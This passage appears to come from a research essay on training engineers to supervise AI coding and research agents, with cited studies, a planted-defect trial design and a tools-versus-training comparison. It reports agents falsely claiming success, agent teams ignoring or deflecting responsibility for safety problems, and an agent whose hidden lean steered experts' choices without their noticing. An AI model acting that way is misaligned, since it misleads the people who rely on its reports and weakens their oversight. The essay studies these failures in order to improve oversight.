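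Late discovery of errors is also a reason to prefer organised feedback to learning on the job. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but they learn little about checking its work in that time if they seldom find out what they missed.

### Several agents at once and models that change

People in the early flight simulations noticed failures easily when monitoring was their only job, but missed them when they also had to fly. An engineer with several agents running is more like the second group. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that interactive agents in Anthropic's research organisation worked 19 hours for every hour that staff worked, which would be 760 agent hours for someone with a 40-hour week. Meetings compete for attention too, and the median employee spends 20% more time in them than a year earlier, according to *‘An army of Claudes,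 with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say this, but the correlation was weak (0.24).

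The case for extra practice with one agent is weaker here, because practice does not increase how much attention a person has. Limiting how many agents a person runs at once might help more. If that is impossible, trainees should at least practise with as many agents as they will supervise, since those who can concentrate on a single change could perform better in the course than they will at work.

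Agents that work together can also fail in ways that a lone agent would not. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks such as building software to prioritise patients with suspected sepsis. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore problems or deflect responsibility for them. Because every part of such a system might pass review on its own, a course for engineers who supervise teams of agents needs to include some faults that appear only when the parts are combined.

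The aircraft and baggage scanners in the experiments stayed much the same from training to test, while coding models change every few months. Lessons about where one model makes mistakes therefore go out of date fastest. Knowledge of the codebase and the habit of working out an expected result should last longer, because neither depends on which model wrote the code. This is an inference from how the skills work, as the experiments with reading techniques did not test these skills on code from successive models.

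### Checking research agents

Some of a research agent's mistakes are ordinary defects, such as letting test data leak into the training data or comparing a new method with a badly configured old one. Trainers can plant such errors and give feedback, as they can with faulty code. But research also involves choices that have no answer key, and people seem to leave many of those to the agent.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Participants made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. For each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for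 it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. This is another reason not to judge a training course by how much engineers say they relied on an agent.

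It was reasonable to follow the agent here, because both options were sound and participants had heard a good argument for one of them. Someone with a deadline might sensibly accept it. But the choices can determine the conclusion. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four coin flips alone predicted 82% of participants' recommendations on whether to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

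The trial is also a limited guide to real research because participants worked for only about an hour on an invented case, and people may defend their choices harder when their own project is at stake. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but late registration is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

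Having researchers commit to a choice before they consult the agent may not protect them from its influence. Among participants who had already taken a side, the agent's lean still made a difference of 53 percentage points in how often they switched. Running the analysis both ways may be a better habit to teach, because it shows whether the choice matters. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, suggests instructing the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Nobody in the trial tried either of these two methods.

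A trainer could measure the effect of such a course by using the same coin-flip method. If, in 86% of cases, trained researchers still chose whichever option the agent happened to favour, the course would have failed, however thoughtful their explanations sounded. A lower figure would mean they were more independent of the agent, but not necessarily that their research was better.

Feedback is even harder to give when trainees must judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 57 researchers rate the same idea repeatedly, and the average rating rose by 0.61 points on a ten-point scale. If a trainer marks trainees against an expert's scores, some of the trainees' apparent errors may be due to changes in the expert's standards.

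### A trial of training with planted defects

For defects that have a right answer, the comparison suggests a course of practice reviews containing several types of silent defect, with feedback after each review. An employer could test such a course.

1. The trainer collects mistakes that the company's current agent really made, such as boundary errors, missing permission checks and false claims of success.
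2. Every engineer reviews 24 practice changes over four weeks, eight of them faulty. A random half get feedback after each review, including the faulty line when they miss a defect and an explanation when they reject sound code. The others get none.
3. Six weeks later, everyone reviews 18 changes written by a newer model, without feedback or aids. Six contain silent defects of types that did not appear in the practice, and 12 are sound.

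Using the agent's own mistakes matters because inserted bugs may not be representative of them. At Auckland, the inserted bugs took much smaller edits to repair than the assistant's own errors. Both groups get the same amount of practice, so a difference between them would show the effect of the feedback. To find out whether the whole course is more effective than ordinary work, the employer would need a third group that does no practice reviews.

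Suppose engineers without feedback catch 40% of the defects, about the same as in the coding experiment, and the employer wants to detect an increase to 60%. The number of independent reviews of faulty code needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. But reviews by the same engineer are not independent, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2 and each person reviews six faulty changes, the requirement grows by a factor of:

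1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2

Each group then needs about 190 reviews, or 32 engineers. The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Engineers per group |
|---|---|
| As above | 32 |
| Correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 48 |
| Twelve faulty changes each instead of six | 26 |
| Catches rise only to 50% | 129 |
| Also able to detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to 20% | 53 |

The last row matters because feedback might only make engineers more suspicious. If catches rose from 40% to 60% while false alarms rose from 10% to 20%, d' would rise only from 1.03 to 1.09. With 32 engineers in each group, the trial would fail to detect that rise in false alarms about four times in ten. An employer who wants to distinguish skill from suspicion should therefore recruit 53 per group, and more if some are likely to drop out.

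Even then, six defects are a narrow basis for a conclusion, because the catch rate in the coding experiment varied so much between defects. Drawing each engineer's six from a pool of perhaps 30 would be better. Adding a few changes with familiar types of defect would also help explain a disappointing result. If trained engineers did better on those but not on the new types, they would have retained the lesson but not applied it to new types of defect.

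At 15 minutes a review, the test would take 106 engineers about 480 hours in total, not counting practice. Several companies could split those hours, because the course doesn't depend on any one company's code.

### Would better tools help more?

An employer might reasonably spend that money on stronger tests, automated review and agents with fewer permissions. Tools reach every engineer at once, and their effect doesn't fade as people forget their training. The case for tools is especially strong for risky actions. If a sandbox keeps an agent away from the production database, it matters much less whether a tired engineer reads the request. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 34% of the answers mentioned limits such as permissions and safeguards, and 19% mentioned ways to contain or undo mistakes.

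Tools that make automation easier to understand also have a good record. Wickens cites a review of 15 studies of this "transparency". Twelve found that it reduced the harm when automation failed, and none found that it made matters worse. Transparency in those studies included showing the raw data behind a recommendation, which lets people check the recommendation. An agent's written account of its own work may be less useful, because the account can be wrong too.

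For finished changes, the choice is less clear. Suppose an agent introduces 100 silent defects, engineers catch 40% of the defects that reach them, and training would raise that to 60%. Suppose also that a new automated reviewer removes half of the defects before the engineers see them.

| | Defects reaching engineers | Share engineers catch | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 40% | 60 |
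| Training only | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Tool only | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| Both | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Tool only, but it removes the easier half | 50 | 20% | 40 |

With these numbers, the tool beats the training unless it mostly removes defects that engineers would have caught anyway, in which case the two do equally well. Engineers might also check less if they know a tool has already checked the code. The remaining defects would be rarer too, which makes people more reluctant to report them. Wu and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that people get less practice at catching failures when a system fails less often. Better tools could therefore increase engineers' need for deliberate practice.

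Tools can also share the agent's blind spots. Developers gave agents a lot of autonomy most often in testing (53%), so tests meant to catch an agent's misunderstanding may contain it too. Jones found that having agents criticise each other's work did not reliably make teams as safe as single agents, although appointing one agent as safety lead did.

Some tools depend on how carefully the engineer reviews changes. Hedwig, an agent that Shukla and colleagues built, learns from an engineer's approvals and refusals when to ask for permission. After five approvals of changes to a file, it is less likely to ask about that file again. If the engineer approved all five without reading them, Hedwig would learn to ask less often about a file whose changes nobody had reviewed. In a small demonstration, Hedwig paused for all four changes that a cautious developer would have wanted to see, while Claude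 Code paused for two of them despite written instructions. But the developer's past decisions were simulated, and no real users took part.

A company could test both the automated reviewer and the training in the planted-defect trial by giving the reviewer to a random half of each group and counting the defects that get past both the tool and the engineer. If neither the tool nor the training changes the effect of the other, the company can estimate both effects from the same engineers. Finding out whether the tool makes the training less useful would take about four times as many people.
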